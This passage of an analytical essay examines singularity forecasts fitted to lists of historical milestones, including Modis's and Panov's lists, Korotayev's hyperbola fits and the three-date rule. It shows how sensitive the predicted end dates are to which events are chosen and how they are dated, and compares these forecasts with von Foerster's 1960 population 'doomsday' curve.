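The result doesn't transfer directly to milestones, because it concerns the sizes of objects and milestones are counts of events. Perreault also doubts how far it extends to institutions or modern information technology. But it does raise a problem for the equal-importance assumption. If a 1,000-year interval between milestones contains as much change as a 100-year one, the milestone rate rises tenfold from the longer interval to the shorter. Perreault's objects typically changed more over the longer span, so treating the two amounts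 as equal would exaggerate the acceleration.

Gaps in the record can also create milestones. *Game-Changing Innovations* points out that slow, continuous change can leave so few traces that it looks like a sudden jump. Some of the prehistoric "revolutions" on these lists may have lasted thousands of years.

### What forgetting can't explain

If writers fill a fixed quota of events for each period, their lists are not evidence for or against acceleration, so this argument doesn't show that change has been steady.

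Even after Perreault's own correction, his data show tools and buildings changing faster than animals. Over equal spans of a thousand years, tools and buildings changed in size by about 42 per cent and animals by about 6 per cent. So change did speed up when culture joined genes as a source of new abilities. Adams had measurements as well as impressions, and estimated that the power available to society, in units such as horsepower, had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900.

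In the baseline list, mass production and computing are 32 years apart. If milestones had always come at that pace, about 2,800 events as important as mass production would have happened between language and agriculture and been forgotten without leaving a trace. This is very hard to believe, because the archaeological record contains long periods of stability. For example, hunters in northern Asia kept using the same type of small stone blades for more than three thousand years.

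Keeping the same pace between printing and mass production would require only about thirteen extra milestones, which are easy to find: Columbus, the Reformation, Copernicus, the telescope, Newton's physics, the steam engine, vaccination, the railway, the telegraph, natural selection, germ theory, electric power and the aeroplane. The memory hypothesis is therefore weakest for prehistory and strongest for the last five or six centuries, the period on which Modis's forecast mainly depends. But six of the thirteen fall in the 340 years before 1790 and seven in the 123 years after it, which could reflect either a real acceleration or the same bias in whoever picks them.

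## What a near-perfect fit does and does not show

Korotayev found two lists of milestones that give almost the same curve, and this is the best quantitative evidence that the milestones follow a law. Selective memory and editorial habit can both make the events in a list cluster towards the present, but two people working separately from different books would presumably have different habits, so we might expect their lists to give different curves.

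### Two lists, one curve

Korotayev published the analysis in 2018, and Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, repeated it with the same results. To the milestone rates on each list he fitted the curve

rate = C / (t* − t)^β

and looked for the singularity date t* that gave the best fit.

| List | C | β | t* | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's canonical milestones | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
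| Panov's biospheric revolutions | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). With β rounded to 1, the first formula becomes 2.054/(2029 − t). It gives a rate of about one milestone per century at 200 years before 2029, one per thousand years at 2,000 years before, and one per billion years at two billion years before.

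The only alternative Korotayev tested was an exponential in calendar time, which had an R² of 0.28. His best-fitting exponential implies that milestones should now be arriving more than 140,000 years apart, so growth by a constant percentage cannot describe the whole list. But the exponential is a weak alternative, and he did not test the logistic curve that *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* fits to the same milestones.

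Korotayev's best argument is that the lists are independent. Modis worked in Geneva from eleven sources, all in English. Panov worked in Moscow from thirty, of which eighteen were Russian works and nine were Russian translations. The two reference lists have no source in common, and Panov did not read Modis's paper until Korotayev sent it to him in 2018. Korotayev used the Russian version of Panov's list because the English version added articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also consulted.

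The lists differ in content too. At least seven of Modis's milestones have no counterpart in Panov's list, and only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. If the curve came from one author's peculiar choice of events, we would not expect the other author's list to produce it too.

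### Why the exponent comes out at 1

Both exponents are almost exactly 1, although neither Modis nor Panov had tried to fit this equation. This adds no evidence, because an exponent of 1 follows from a fixed ratio between successive intervals, which Panov had already reported. Korotayev was nevertheless even more impressed by the exponents than by the dates.

Suppose the intervals shrink by a ratio a and the series ends at t*. If the time left at one milestone is x, the time left at the next is x/a. The interval between them is

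x − x/a = x(a − 1)/a

The milestone rate is therefore

rate = [a/(a − 1)] / x = [a/(a − 1)] / (t* − t)

The exponent is exactly 1 for any ratio. Only the constant C changes, from 2 for a ratio of 2 to about 1.6 for Panov's 2.67 and 1.5 for a ratio of 3. Two authors who divide history about equally finely will therefore get similar constants, even if they choose different events.

Panov's fitted constant is 1.886 instead of 1.6 mainly because his fitted exponent is slightly above 1. Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.01 lowers the curve by about a fifth at a distance of four billion years, and a larger constant compensates for this.

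Korotayev himself derives the hyperbola from Panov's ratio in an appendix. He treats the rate as changing smoothly, which gives C = 1/ln a, where a is the ratio. For a ratio of 2.67, C is about 1.02. He adds in a footnote that C moves closer to 1 if each rate is plotted at the middle of its interval instead of the start. So the value of C depends partly on a plotting convention and has no deeper meaning.

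### How R² gets so high

Both quantities in the fit come from the same column of dates. A point's horizontal position is the time from a milestone to t*, and its vertical position depends on the time from that milestone to the next. An R² of 0.999 is therefore less remarkable than it would be if someone had measured two separate quantities, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas.

The interval between a milestone and its successor is part of the time from that milestone to 2029, which keeps the points close to the curve, much as on Kurzweil's log-log chart. For a milestone 2,000 years before 2029, the curve predicts an interval of about 970 years, and the interval can't exceed 2,000 years if the successor also comes before 2029. Longer intervals plot lower, so the point can't fall much more than a factor of two below the curve. For the point to lie ten times above the curve, the successor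 would have to come within a century, and a list-maker would probably merge two events that close together into one milestone.

The milestones range from ten billion years before 2029 to 79 years before it, a factor of more than 100 million. R² measures the fit's errors relative to this range on a logarithmic scale, so even large errors hardly lower it.

Even with an R² of 0.9989, the intervals on Modis's list typically differ from the curve by about 20 per cent, and some differ by much more. The curve predicts an interval of 102 million years after the first mammals, but the list has 71 million. It predicts 1.1 million years after the first stone tools, but the list has 1.6 million.

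The intervals between the six baseline milestones, from language to computing, shrink very unevenly, yet the milestones still give an R² of 0.985 when the end date is set at 2029. Even a set of 26 milestones placed at random on a logarithmic scale running back from 2029 would typically give an R² of about 0.97, and the exponent would usually be within 0.05 of 1.

Modis's and Panov's lists do better than chance, which means that their milestones are more evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale than random ones would be. This could reflect a law of history or the way the lists were edited. Modis merged neighbouring events into clusters, which removed the very short intervals that would have produced the worst misses.

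Korotayev came across the problem in his 2024 paper, when he applied the same method to the early universe. He listed phases since the Big Bang, such as the formation of the first atomic nuclei and the first stars, and found that their rate fell in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, with an R² of 0.999996.

The paper then says this correlation "seems too good". The quark epoch, for example, began a trillionth of a second after the Big Bang and ended ten millionths of a second after it. The length of the phase therefore differs from its end date by only one part in ten million, and a graph of length against end date is bound to give a straight line. The paper concludes that this is not "a good test for a singularity trend".

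One suggestion is to plot the time of each event against its place in the sequence. This lowered R² for the early universe to 0.97. Korotayev still thinks the cosmic pattern is real, because physicists know independently how the universe cooled.

The problem is less extreme for life and human history, where each milestone is only two or three times closer to t* than the one before. Modis's list also passes the alternative test, with an R² of about 0.998 if the end date is 2029. But that test is also easy to pass, because any sorted list of dates will correlate strongly with its own numbering. Panov's original method was of this kind, and it estimated the ratio and the end date without first calculating milestone rates.

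### Which milestones fix the date

The high R² also does little to support the date of 2029, even though the data span billions of years, because nearly all of the events would fit a date a century later about as well. Moving t* from 2029 to 2129 increases its distance from 3000 BCE by 2 per cent, far less than the typical error of the fit, but increases its distance from 1995 fourfold.

With t* fixed at 2129, Modis's list gives an R² of 0.998, compared with 0.999 for 2029. The sum of squared errors is about two thirds larger for 2129, so the earlier date does fit better, but most of the increase comes from two milestones, those of 1900 and 1950.

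Each milestone can also give its own estimate of t*. The time left according to the curve is C times the milestone's interval, and adding this to the milestone's date gives t*. The table shows these estimates for both lists from agriculture onwards, with the exponent rounded to 1 and the midpoint used wherever Panov gives a range.

| Milestone | Modis's date | t* from this milestone alone | Panov's date | t* from this milestone alone |
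|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 9000 BCE | 3515 | 8500 BCE | 930 |
| Writing, first states | 2907 BCE | 2166 | 3500 BCE | 1875 |
| Classical Greece, the Buddha | 437 BCE | 1611 | 650 BCE | 1547 |
| Fall of Rome, spread of Islam | 560 | 2411 | 515 | 2373 |
| Printing | 1461 | 2106 | 1500 | 2132 |
| Steam power | 1775 | 2032 | 1835 | 2052 |
| Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes | 1900 | 2003 | none | |
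| Nuclear energy and the transistor (Modis), information revolution (Panov) | 1950 | 2042 | 1950 | 2027 |
| Internet, global networks | 1995 | | 1991 | |

The older milestones give poor estimates of the singularity's date. Agriculture puts it in the fourth millennium on one list and in the tenth century on the other. The errors are far larger for earlier milestones on Modis's list, where the first mammals put the singularity 64 million years in the past and the first stone tools put it more than a million years in the future. The curve still fits these milestones well by its own standard, because an error of millions of years is small compared with their distance from the present.

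### How surprising the agreement is

The table also weakens the argument from independence. Korotayev shows that the lists differ greatly between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, but that period has practically no effect on the date. The lists are almost the same in the period that does affect the date. Each of Panov's milestones from agriculture onwards has a counterpart on Modis's list, which adds only one, for 1900.

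Standard textbook history is enough to explain this agreement, as it is for Kurzweil's fifteen lists. Russian and Western textbooks both divide the past into early civilisations, classical antiquity, the Middle Ages, the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, so the authors did not need to share a source.

Both authors also worked at about the same time. Modis published in 2002 and counted his dates back from 2000, and Panov presented his results in 2003. Both put a milestone at 1950 and the next one in the 1990s, so the last interval is 45 years in Modis's list and 41 years in Panov's.

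A writer around 2000 who lists milestones in 1950 and the 1990s has a last interval of 40 to 49 years. With a constant between 1.5 and 2, that interval alone puts the singularity date between about 2010 and 2050. If every date in that range were equally likely, two lists would agree to within two years about one time in ten, which is a mild coincidence. A list shaped only by memory would also end near the year of writing.

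Korotayev doesn't rely on the exact dates either. In a footnote on how close they are to the date from the 1960 population curve, he warns of "a very high degree of coincidence". He takes the common shape as the real evidence of a law. But a fixed ratio produces that shape, and both lists have a roughly fixed ratio, which may come from history itself or from the way people divide it.

### Combining old things into new ones

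A law would be more convincing with a mechanism behind it. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) offers one in which new things arise by combining old ones. It builds on the theory of the adjacent possible, associated with the biologist Stuart Kauffman. The adjacent possible is everything one step away from what already exists. A smartphone entered it only once there were mobile phones, touchscreens and small computers.

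Each added thing roughly doubles the number of possible combinations. Three things can form seven combinations (three singles, three pairs and one set of three), four can form fifteen, and M can form 2^M − 1.

Most combinations are useless, and large ones are harder to make work. The model therefore gives every combination of i things a weight of αⁱ, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a single thing counts as 0.5, a pair as 0.25 and a set of three as 0.125. Adding up all the weights gives (1 + α)^M − 1. For large M, the milestone rate is therefore approximately

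rate = ν(1 + α)^M

where M is the number of milestones so far and ν sets the time scale. Every new milestone multiplies the rate by 1 + α. This amounts to a fixed interval ratio, and in continuous time it produces the same hyperbola that Korotayev fitted.

This reasonably explains why innovation might speed up at a steady ratio. It is more specific than Kurzweil's feedback argument, which allowed either exponential or faster growth. But Bellina and colleagues chose to count all possible combinations because they knew of no particular mechanism behind the milestones. When they count only pairs, the model gives a different hyperbola, which they use for population. A further variant, for American patents, gives exponential growth with no singularity date. Because the framework can produce all these curves, matching one of them gives it little support.

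The interval ratios on both lists are also too high. Because α cannot exceed 1, a new milestone can at most double the rate once there are more than a few things to combine. The ratio should therefore be no higher than 2, but it is about 2.1 on Modis's list and 2.67 on Panov's.

Bellina and colleagues nevertheless report values of α below 1, at 0.670 for Modis and 0.837 for Panov. They treat the average rate over the whole interval after a milestone as the rate at its start. Since the rate rises during the interval in their continuous model, this makes the acceleration look weaker than it is. Calculating α directly from the interval ratios gives about 1.1 for Modis and 1.67 for Panov. Values above 1 would mean that large combinations succeed more easily than small ones, the opposite of what the model assumes. This version of the model does not reproduce the lists, though combining old things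 may well be part of how technology accelerates.

### Whether the curve ever reaches infinity

Bellina and colleagues argue that the singularity comes from treating time as continuous. Real milestones arrive one by one. If the model moves forward in fixed steps, say a year at a time, it adds a finite amount at each step, so it stays finite at every date.

This is correct, but anyone living through such growth would hardly notice the difference between yearly steps and a smooth curve. The hyperbola 80/(80 − t) grows each year by about its own square divided by 80. Calculated in yearly steps, the value always stays finite, and it reaches 80 about four years later than the smooth curve does. The next four steps take it to 160, 480, 3,360 and 144,480.

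They also use a stepwise version to forecast the next two canonical milestones, for 2045 and 2065. Their singularity date for this list is about 2058, so they take the second forecast as evidence that a discrete model can continue past the singularity. But this version steps forward one milestone at a time instead of one year at a time. Each step multiplies the rate by 1.513, so the intervals run 45, 30, 20, 13 years and so on. These intervals add up to about 133 years, so infinitely many milestones would still arrive by around 2103, 45 years after the original singularity date.

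All these dates are also twenty years too late, because the paper counts Modis's milestones back from 2020, whereas Modis counted from 2000. The paper therefore puts the Internet milestone in 2015 instead of 1995. After correction, the next two milestones fall in 2025 and 2045, the smooth curve becomes infinite in 2038, and the stepwise series ends around 2083. The 2025 forecast is close to the 2023 date that Modis later gave for AI, but many curves through two intervals of 50 and 45 years would have given a similar date.

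Bellina and colleagues' claim that it is "almost impossible" to estimate a reliable singularity date is better supported. They refitted both lists with a slightly different technique and got 2058 ± 18 for Modis and 2016 ± 3 for Panov. These dates are 42 years apart, or 22 after the correction, whereas Korotayev's were two years apart. The events were the same, so Korotayev's close agreement depended partly on how he fitted the curves.

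The small error of ±3 years for Panov's list is also misleading. It measures how closely the points lie to the line, assuming that the model is right and its starting point is exact. The fit takes its starting point from the 1950 milestone and its interval of about 40 years. Choosing a different last milestone would move the forecast date by much more than three years, and the paper reporting the fit calls the result arbitrary for this reason.

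They also reject Korotayev's interpretation of the date as a sign that change is about to slow down. Something outside the model, such as a shortage of resources, would have to cause the slowdown. Since the formula contains no such limit, we can't use its singularity date to predict when one will take effect. Change could stop following the hyperbola a year before t* or a thousand years before.

### Why population is a different curve

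Korotayev calls the equation for milestones "entirely identical" to the one for world population. Bellina and colleagues consider this a mistake, because the population hyperbola gives the number of people alive, whereas the milestone hyperbola gives a rate, the number of milestones per year.

If the time left falls from 1,000 years to 10, the population on the hyperbola becomes 100 times as large, but the total number of milestones increases by only nine or ten. The number of people added each year becomes 10,000 times as high, while the number of milestones per year becomes 100 times as high.

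The criticism is partly unfair, since Korotayev sets out this difference in his own appendix. He then tries to connect the two curves with calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that world population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, close to Panov's interval ratio of 2.67. Korotayev concludes that the match is no coincidence and that population and milestones are two aspects of a single process. He proposes that more people produce more inventions, which allow more people to live.

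That mechanism may be right, but Fomin's match is weak evidence for it. If population follows a hyperbola that ends in 2027, it multiplies by 2.67 whenever the time left until 2027 shrinks by a factor of 2.67. Panov's revolutions are spaced so that the time left shrinks by about this factor at each step. Any events with the same spacing would produce the same match, whether or not they affected population.

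## How far the predicted date moves when events or dates change

The six baseline milestones, from language to computing, give an end date of 1947 under the three-date rule. A forecaster could get a more attractive date by changing one or two entries, and could easily defend each change.

### Recalculating the six-event list

The rule adds d2²/(d1 − d2) to the last date, where d1 and d2 are the last two intervals. Here is the baseline list with six alternatives:

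| Change to the baseline list | Last three dates | d1 and d2 | Calculation | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1450, 1913, 1945 | 463, 32 | 1945 + 32²/431 | 1947 |
| Industrial production (1800) replaces mass production | 1450, 1800, 1945 | 350, 145 | 1945 + 145²/205 | 2048 |
| The same, with computing dated to the microprocessor (1971) | 1450, 1800, 1971 | 350, 171 | 1971 + 171²/179 | 2134 |
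| Mass production left out | 3200 BCE, 1450, 1945 | 4,650, 495 | 1945 + 495²/4,155 | 2004 |
| Chinese woodblock printing (about 700) and industrial production (1800) | 700, 1800, 1945 | 1,100, 145 | 1945 + 145²/955 | 1967 |
| Industrial production (1800), with AI added (2022) | 1800, 1945, 2022 | 145, 77 | 2022 + 77²/68 | 2109 |
| Mass production kept, with AI added (2022) | 1913, 1945, 2022 | 32, 77 | Intervals lengthen | None |

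The second row gives 2048, three years after Kurzweil's 2045. It differs from the first row only in which of Kelly's two wordings the list uses, and changing the wording moves the end date by a century.

### Why a small change can matter so much

The rule is easier to understand in terms of the interval ratio, r = d1/d2:

t* = last date + d2/(r − 1)

If the last interval is half as long as the one before it, r is 2 and the series ends after one more interval of the same length as the last. If r is 14, the remaining time is a thirteenth of the last interval, and if r is 1.1, it is ten times the last interval. Small changes in the dates therefore move the end date a very long way when the last two intervals are nearly equal. For example, mass production in 1913, the microprocessor in 1971 and AI in 2022 are 58 and 51 years apart, so the predicted end date is 2022 + 51²/7, or about 2394.

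In the version that ends in 2048, r is about 2.4. Dating computing one year later moves the end date about three years later. Dating industrial production one year later moves it about two and a half years earlier, and dating printing one year later moves it only six months later. A ten-year error in the date of a recent milestone can therefore move the forecast by about 30 years.

The baseline list is much less sensitive, because its last ratio is about 14. Replacing Gutenberg's press with woodblock printing, a change of 750 years, moves its end date only from 1947 to 1946. But this stability is no reason to trust the list, since its series should have produced infinitely many milestones by 1947.

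### Choices about what to count and when it happened

Changing only how a list treats industry produces four different forecasts. With writing, printing and computing fixed, the predicted date is 1947 if the list includes only mass production, 2048 if only industrial production, 1958 if both and 2004 if neither. All four choices are reasonable. Mass production changed how most goods were made, but one could also call it a late stage of industrialisation.

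The list-maker must also decide whether to date a milestone by its invention or by its widespread use. The first electronic computers of the 1940s served a few government and university projects, and the microprocessor, introduced in 1971, later made computers cheap enough for ordinary offices and homes. Either date is defensible for computing, but a list should apply the same standard throughout. A list that dates computing by its spread and writing by its invention treats the microprocessor as equivalent to the first clay tablets, which very few people could read.

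The predicted date also depends on where the chosen events took place. If industrial production is the next milestone after printing, the end date is 1967 with Chinese woodblocks, 1979 with Chinese movable type of about 1045, and 2048 with Gutenberg. The baseline list moves from Mesopotamia to Germany to Detroit, following whichever place seems most important at the time. No single society went through all six steps in these years, so the intervals can't be checked against any one society's history.

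Splitting an event can move the predicted date as much as adding one. If the first electronic computers and the microprocessor are separate milestones, the last three dates are 1913, 1945 and 1971, and the series ends in 2084. Adding the public release of the World Wide Web in 1991 moves the end to 2058. If a historian counts all three as one computer revolution, the series again ends in 1947.

Panov lets each date move by 30 per cent, which is reasonable for estimating an average ratio over four billion years but very generous for predicting an end date. For his 1950 milestone, that is about 16 years either way. The last three dates in the Russian version of his list are 1830–1840, 1950 and 1991. If the first is set at its midpoint, 1835, the three-date rule gives an end date of 2014. Moving the middle date to 1966 gives 1997, and moving it to 1934 gives 2068.

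### Where the list stops

Forecasters working at different times would get different dates even if they agreed about every event. After 1913, the last three baseline milestones would have been writing, printing and mass production, which give an end date of 1964. Adding computing moves the end date to 1947. Adding AI in 2022 leaves no end date, because the 77 years between computing and AI are longer than the 32 years between mass production and computing.

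The date of AI is also debatable. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, while Modis dates AI to 2023. With industrial production in 1800 and computing in 1945, changing AI's date from 2022 to 2023 moves the predicted end date from 2109 to 2114. Dating AI to the first programs of the 1950s, or treating it as part of computing, would give another end date.

In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev show how much the predicted date depends on where a longer list stops. They divide the past 40,000 years of technology into four systems of production: hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, trade and industry, and a current system based on science and automatic control. Each system has six phases, from its first appearance to the preparation of its successor. They count the start of each phase as a milestone and fit a hyperbola to the rate at which milestones occur,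 which gives a singularity date of 2018.

They then extend the list into the future by assuming that the current system will follow the proportions of earlier ones, in which the six phases took up similar shares. The first phase, for example, takes between 28 and 33 per cent of the total in every system. On this basis they expect new phases to begin around 2030, 2055, 2070 and 2080, and the system to end around 2090. Fitting the extended list gives 2106, the date they also give in a journal version, *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (2020).

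The forecast phases account for the whole 88-year difference. A hyperbola fitted to a list has to end after the last event, so including phases that begin in 2080 rules out any earlier date. Grinin and colleagues call these phase lengths highly hypothetical, but they regard the later date as their main result. They expect growth to slow after a final burst, rather than explode in 2106, partly because older populations will want less innovation.

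Their observed phases also contain a reversal much like the one AI causes in the baseline list. The phase that began in 1929 lasted 26 years and the next lasted 40, so the three-date rule gives no end date. The fitted curve still gives one because it averages over the whole list.

### Fitting all the dates at once

A forecaster can instead fit Panov's straight line to the whole list and choose the end date that puts the points closest to the line. For the six baseline milestones, that date is 1955.

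The fitted date is steadier than the three-date rule's in most cases. Replacing mass production with industrial production moves the fitted date by 16 years, to 1971, compared with a century under the three-date rule. Dating computing to 1971 as well gives 2002 instead of 2134. With AI added, the fit gives 2030 if the list has mass production, where the three-date rule gave no date, and 2034 if it has industrial production, where the rule gave 2109.

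The fit dampens the effect of changing one event because it estimates the interval ratio from the whole list. When industrial production replaces mass production, the last ratio falls from 14 to 2.4, but the ratio of the fitted line falls only from about 6.5 to 5. The three-date rule uses the last ratio directly in its formula, so the full change affects its prediction.

The fitted date still depends mostly on recent events. If Dediu and Levinson are right that speech is about half a million years old, language moves back by 400,000 years, but the fitted date shifts by only six, from 1955 to 1949. As on Panov's and Modis's longer lists, the early milestones help set the slope of the line but barely affect where it ends.

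The fit can be less stable than the three-date rule. Leaving out mass production moves the fitted date by 122 years, from 1955 to 2077, compared with 57 years under the three-date rule. When mass production is on the list, the last two milestones are only 32 years apart, so the fitted date falls soon after them. Removing it makes the last gap the 495 years from printing to computing, and a line with the typical ratio of the older milestones then puts the end more than a century after 1945.

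The forecaster must also choose what to fit. Korotayev fits the milestone rates rather than the time left, which moves the baseline list's date from 1955 to about 1948. A forecaster who takes the ratio from theory has even more freedom. With computing in 1945 and AI in 2022, Schmidhuber's ratio of 2 gives 2099, Panov's 2.67 gives 2068 and Hoggard's 4.669 gives 2043. An exponential or logistic curve fitted to the same milestones gives no singularity date.

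### Grinchenko's series and the published dates

The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko gives the earliest end date among the modern forecasts, 1981. He sees humanity as a hierarchy of control systems that grows by adding levels, each associated with a new information technology. In *Meta-evolution of Nature System* (2006), he calculates "ideal" dates for these stages: speech about 125,000 years ago, writing about 8,200 years ago, the copying of texts around 1440, computers around 1946, networks around 1980 and nanotechnology around 1982. Later stages, such as atomic-scale technology, have the same date as nanotechnology in his table because the intervals have shrunk to almost nothing.

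Grinchenko (2024), in *Exploring the Human History*, keeps the same scheme with slightly different dates. The time left shrinks at each stage by a factor of e^e, or about 15.15, which he takes from Zhirmunsky and Kuzmin's work on critical points in the growth of living things. In the earlier paper he also cites a rule from control engineering that neighbouring levels of a system should differ in speed by a factor of 10 to 20. If the dates for printing and computers stay at 1446 and 1946, a ratio of 10 puts the end in 2002 and a ratio of 20 puts it in 1972.

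Grinchenko's date for writing shows how much his scheme can influence the choice of dates. He acknowledges that his date is 2,000 to 3,000 years earlier than the traditional one. He defends it by citing marks about 11,000 years old on stones from Syria and marks about 8,000 years old on Chinese tortoise shells, though he says the Syrian marks seem to have led to nothing. Moving writing to the baseline date of 3200 BCE, while keeping his dates for printing and computers, changes the three-date rule's prediction from 1981 to 2006.

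His newer paper also gives a peak date for each technology. The copying of texts peaks around 1806, computers around 1970, networks around 2003 and nanotechnology around 2341. The starting dates converge on 1981, but a forecaster who used the peaks instead would find no convergence, because the gaps between them are 164, 33 and 338 years.

The main published dates come from different lists and methods:

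| Author | List | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinchenko | Stages of information technology | Fixed ratio of 15.15 | 1981 |
| Panov | 20 biospheric revolutions | Straight line through the time left | 2004 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Panov's list | Model of combining old things | 2016 |
| Grinin and colleagues | Observed phases of technology | Hyperbola through the rates | 2018 |
| Korotayev | Panov's list | Hyperbola through the rates | 2027 |
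| Korotayev | Modis's canonical milestones | Hyperbola through the rates | 2029 |
| Schmidhuber | Events matched to halving intervals | End date chosen in advance | 2040 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Modis's canonical milestones | Model of combining old things | 2058, or 2038 with the starting year corrected |
| Grinin and colleagues | The same phases, plus future ones | Hyperbola through the rates | 2106 |

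Panov's list alone gives 2004, 2016 or 2027, depending on the method. Panov calculated 2004, which had already passed when his paper came out in 2005, while Korotayev, publishing in 2018, calculated 2027. Panov's margin of 15 years either side doesn't cover this 23-year difference, because it assumes his method.

Summaries of this work can overstate how consistent it is. The historian Akop Nazaretyan wrote that researchers who extrapolated the curve had nearly unanimously arrived at a date around the middle of the twenty-first century. Korotayev checked the studies and found that Snooks had not calculated a singularity date, Kurzweil had not extrapolated a hyperbola, and Panov had arrived at 2004.

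### A list made by stated criteria

Fixed criteria should reduce this freedom. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar studied general purpose technologies, which transform whole economies. To qualify, a technology must start with much room for improvement and eventually become widely used, have many different uses, and make other innovations possible or more valuable. They identified 24, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, and were not trying to predict a singularity.

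The criteria prevent a forecaster from adding the Reformation or pop culture to improve the fit, which Schmidhuber's method allows. They also make disagreements easier to resolve, because critics can ask whether a technology had many uses instead of whether it feels important.

The criteria don't determine how finely to divide history. The list has separate entries for the steam engine, the railway and the iron steamship, and for the internal combustion engine and the motor vehicle. Someone could apply the same criteria and treat the railway as one use of steam power. A technology's wider effects also take decades to appear, so no one can use the criteria to tell quickly whether AI is a new entry or an improvement of the computer. The list nevertheless included nanotechnology before it had transformed anything.

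The forecaster must also choose dates, because many entries are dated only to a century or part of one. That is precise enough for economic history but not for the three-date rule. For example, the rule can be applied to the computer, the Internet and biotechnology, leaving out lean production because it developed over decades. If the computer dates from 1945, the Internet from its first network in 1969 and biotechnology from the first recombinant DNA experiments in 1973, the series ends in 1974. If the Internet instead dates from the public release of the Web in 1991, it becomes the last milestone and the series ends in 2023.

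Counting entries by period avoids some of this false precision. Six of the technologies date from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and seven from the twentieth. If they followed Korotayev's hyperbola for Modis's milestones, there would be more than twice as many in the twentieth century as between 1775 and 1900. With only 13 technologies in the two periods, the difference between the list and the curve could easily be chance. Still, the list made with the clearest criteria gives little support for a steep acceleration at the end, the part that matters most for the forecast.

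### Checks for a forecast of this kind

A forecaster should at least report what happens when each event is left out in turn. For the baseline list, the whole-list fit gives these dates:

| Event left out | Best-fitting end date |
|---|---|
| None | 1955 |
| Language | 1953 |
| Agriculture | 1947 |
| Writing | 1947 |
| Printing | 1950 |
| Mass production | 2077 |
| Computing | 2037 |

Leaving out any of the four oldest events moves the predicted date by no more than eight years, but leaving out either of the last two moves it by 82 or 122 years. Giving a single date with a small margin of error would hide how much the prediction depends on those last two events.

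Leaving out the last event also tests how well the method predicts. Extrapolating from the first five milestones puts the next one around 2012, but computing arrived in 1945. This 67-year error leaves little reason to trust the method's date for an unknown milestone. Forecasters with longer lists could repeat the test at several stopping points and report all the errors.

The forecast should also cover the plausible range of dates for every event. For example, printing could be dated to 700 or 1450, industry to 1800 or 1913, and computing to 1945 or 1971. Under the three-date rule, the eight combinations give end dates of 1946, 1947, 1967, 1974, 1979, 2002, 2048 and 2134. Six have already passed, and the other two are 86 years apart. Choosing 2048 because it is still in the future would mean selecting the event dates by the answer they give.

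These checks show how easily the predicted date moves, but they can't correct for choices the forecaster made after seeing the results. To prevent such choices, the forecaster should publish the definition of a milestone, the rule for dating it, the treatment of overlapping events, the last year covered and the curve before calculating anything. People who don't know the expected pattern should then choose and date the events. The forecaster should also state what would count as the next milestone and by when it must arrive, so that a missed deadline counts against the forecast.

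## What population, output and invention counts show instead

A forecaster who projects a measured quantity, such as the number of people alive, doesn't have to decide what counts as a milestone. Other people can repeat the measurement and check the forecast when its date arrives. The most famous forecast of this kind was for 13 November 2026.

### The population forecast for November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in Science in 1960. In most models of animal populations, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food, which produces a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at feeding and protecting itself. If the growth rate is proportional to the number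 of people, N, then

dN/dt = aN²

where a is a constant. This is the runaway feedback that Kurzweil later considered and rejected for knowledge, and its solution is the hyperbola C/(t* − t).

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7 per cent. The exponent is close to 1, as it was for milestones, but here it is a real finding, because population and date are separate quantities.

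The end date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time left. These are the formula's values for the middle of each year, next to United Nations estimates:

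| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades the formula did well and, if anything, predicted too few people. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to fail around 1993. Shendruk (2026) also says it held until the 1990s, in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Korotayev, however, puts the break in the early 1970s.

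Both dates are right, because the growth rate fell below the curve about twenty years before the total did. The growth rate on the curve is roughly one divided by the years left, so it should have risen from 1.7 per cent a year in 1970 to 2.1 per cent in 1980. The actual rate had peaked in the 1960s, and it fell below the curve's rate in the 1970s as it declined from about 2 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. But by then there were about 13 per cent more people than the formula predicted, so the curve took another twenty years to catch up with the total.

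On the forecast date, the world had a little over eight billion people. The forecast will still be wrong in 2032, at the end of its margin of error.

Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which predicted infinity only if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Its last section proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. The equation couldn't be used to predict when, or whether, people would have fewer children.

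### Charlemagne and Napoleon

Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that much earlier forecasters could have found nearly the same date. They wrote that, with the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30.

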